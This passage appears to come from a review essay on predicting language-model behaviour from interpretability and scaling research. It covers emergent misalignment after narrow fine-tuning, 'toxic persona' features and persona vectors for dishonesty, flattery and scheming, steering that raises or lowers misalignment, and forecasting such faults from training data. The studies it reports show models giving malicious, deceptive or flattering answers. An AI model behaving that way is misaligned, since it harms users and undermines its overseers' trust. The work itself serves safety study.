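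| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other networks with the same depth and weight decay are available, there is no need to analyze a network's internals, because the settings alone predict the rule better. Internal analysis becomes valuable when the settings are new.

Some of the heads predicted that a network would follow the rule but didn't help it do so. When the researchers made all the attention uniform, networks with one type of nesting head followed the rule less, as expected, but networks with another type followed it more, which suggests that the second type had been working against the rule. The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated. A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

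In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that knowing a language model's internal causal mechanisms helps predict whether it will answer a particular prompt correctly. In one task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two amounts, and an intermediate variable records how the price compares with them. The researchers located such variables in the activations, copied their values from a new prompt into the processing of prompts the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the output changed as the known mechanism requires. If it did not, the model was probably not using that mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer was more likely to be wrong.

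This method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests with altered prompts. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, for instance, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. But it did no better than confidence on ordinary questions from a multi-subject exam. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions share little except their multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism.

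The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. A side effect of learning a rule can show which rule a network has learned, even if the side effect doesn't help the network apply the rule. Predicting whether a particular answer is right depends more on knowing whether the relevant mechanism is working on that prompt. Both studies are still some way from predicting how a chatbot will behave in a new situation, where nobody has listed the possible rules in advance.

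Features can also stop working when the type of text changes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that interpretability findings should count as reliable only if they predict such failures.

### Persona features and the effects of steering

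In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehavior.

To look for the cause inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature that normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would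 give such answers, along with the rest of their behavior.

This is good mosaic evidence, because findings about training, features and behavior support the same explanation. The effects also recur in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models and found that steering a single feature could raise a well-behaved model's misalignment to as much as 62%, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

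Steering a model *during* training can have the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model's activations away from the persona direction as it learned. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. But removing the direction from the activations reduced misalignment.

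Removing the persona direction from an activation is easy to confuse with pushing the activation the opposite way. If the activation has a strength of 2 along that direction, removal sets the strength to 0, whereas an opposite push of 5 makes it −3. One plausible explanation of the result is that training adjusts the weights to counteract the push, and the adjustment remains once the push stops. Someone who knew only how steering affects the finished model would have predicted the opposite result.

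### Forecasting misbehavior from the training data

The toxic persona feature can serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixes of good and bad examples, the feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad examples, although their tests found no misbehavior at that level. Misbehavior appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But they measured the feature after fine-tuning, so this warning requires training the model first.

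Other researchers want to forecast from the data alone. In 2025 Runjin Chen and others introduced *persona vectors*, directions in activation space for traits such as dishonesty or flattery. Before fine-tuning, a developer can run the training examples through the model and measure how far their activations point along each vector. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that persona vectors can identify data that will cause a trait, and that adding gradient information improves their accuracy.

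In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The less probable the model had rated the wrong answers beforehand, the more it misbehaved afterwards. In mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% with slightly wrong answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. As the answers got more wrong, the data also pointed further along the persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming, so these vectors would have given a useful warning in this case.

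Persona vectors did not help predict misalignment in a harder comparison. For each of 12 news events, the researchers had the model write two sets of answers that asserted the same false outcome. They instructed the model to assert the falsehood for one set and described a world in which the outcome was true for the other. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The answers written under the bare instruction caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the persona vectors gave similar readings for both sets. The readings showed that the data were false but did not show how much misalignment the data would cause.

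A different measurement, from a probe that uses a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, did track the harm. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, misalignment was highest where the probe still scored the real outcome as more true than the false one the model had learned to assert. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. This is a strong clue about the mechanism, but the measurement also requires training the model first.

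The most direct test of forecasting so far uses almost no internal analysis. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected over 5,000 cases in which a model either did or did not develop a particular fault after fine-tuning on a particular dataset. Their forecaster combines four measurements:

- how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, according to a language model that inspects the data
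- how broadly the dataset encourages misbehavior of any kind
- how often the model already showed the fault before fine-tuning

The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 when tested on unfamiliar datasets and on models more capable than those it had learned from. Leading language models that made a forecast after just reading a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The forecaster's probabilities were also fairly accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The fault appeared in about 22% of test cases, and always forecasting 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The forecaster scored 0.13. However, Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and filtering real training data using these signals had little clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

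Such a forecaster supports pluralism less than it seems to. It combines partial indicators without describing a mechanism, but it relies almost entirely on the measure of *broad* misbehavior, which Chen and colleagues included because earlier research had traced emergent misalignment to a broad persona. In Danks's terms, a finding about features constrained the forecast with respect to predictive accuracy.

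### How far a learned behavior spreads

Even if developers can't forecast misbehavior before training, they may be able to measure it in one area and predict it in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or flattering answers about one topic and tested them on others. The rates of bad behavior followed approximately the rule

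Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ),

where *p*ᵢₙ is the rate on the training topic and *p*ₒᵤₜ the rate on another topic. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. To take invented values, suppose *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.5. A model with unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then have them on 31% of home-repair questions. At 84% on medical questions the prediction is 50%, and at 98% it is 69%.

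Roughly the same line held for models of different sizes and designs. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variance for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. There were exceptions, such as one pair of topics for which one model had a slope of 0.16 while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

Changing the learning rate or the weight decay mostly moved models along the line. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe answers, so a model could learn the behavior on one topic with less effect on others. The line is a promising candidate for a recurring pattern in Levy's sense, but nobody has yet shown that the same causal structure produces it in every model.

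Predictions for individual questions are less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. That is useful for deciding what to test first, but much of the variation depends on the training data and on chance.

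Several rounds of training make forecasting harder still, because their effects can interact. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviors without visibly changing either. If developers later fine-tune the model to show one of them, the other appears too. Tests between the two rounds of training could miss the link.

### From average loss to particular tasks

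A larger model's average loss may fall as its scaling law predicts while its performance on some tasks users care about fails to improve or gets worse.

The way researchers score a task can also make steady progress on each step look like a sudden new ability. Suppose that a problem has ten steps, that errors are independent, and that larger models get each step right 80%, 90% and then 95% of the time. If researchers count only complete solutions, the success rate rises from 11% to 35% to 60%.

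According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But the trend in earlier models failed to predict GPT-4's performance on a task that requires judging a bet by its odds rather than its result. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

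Such failures seem to be common. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed published results in 2025 and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. Developers can still forecast performance on many tasks by measuring smaller models on them directly, but an accurate forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of task performance.

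### Which view has delivered which prediction

| Target | What researchers can predict | View that has delivered it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | What happens when they silence or steer known parts | Mosaic | Other parts compensate, and steering during training can backfire |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether an answer is correct | Mosaic | Works best if the mechanism is well known |
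| Unfamiliar inputs | Which rule a network has learned | Pluralist | Shown only in small networks with known candidate rules |
| Unfamiliar inputs | How far a bad behavior spreads to other topics | Pattern | Requires measuring the behavior after training |
| New training run | A good learning rate, and where the sharpness settles | Single theory | Does not show which behavior the model will learn |
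| New training run | Whether a dataset will cause a particular fault | Pluralist | Tested mainly with multiple-choice questions |
| Aggregate | The loss of a larger model | Single theory, in part | The exponent comes from measurements, and particular tasks may not follow the trend |

Some of these attributions are debatable. Anyone can fit a scaling law without believing in a single theory, and a mechanist could use the forecasts listed as pluralist.

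The clearest gap in the table is the mosaic view's missing entry for new training runs. Its successes are with networks that already exist, where researchers can find their parts and experiment on them. Knowledge of persona features improved forecasts of misalignment, but only by suggesting what to look for in the data. A stronger result would be to predict from known features, before training, which of the two sets of false answers in the experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would do more harm.
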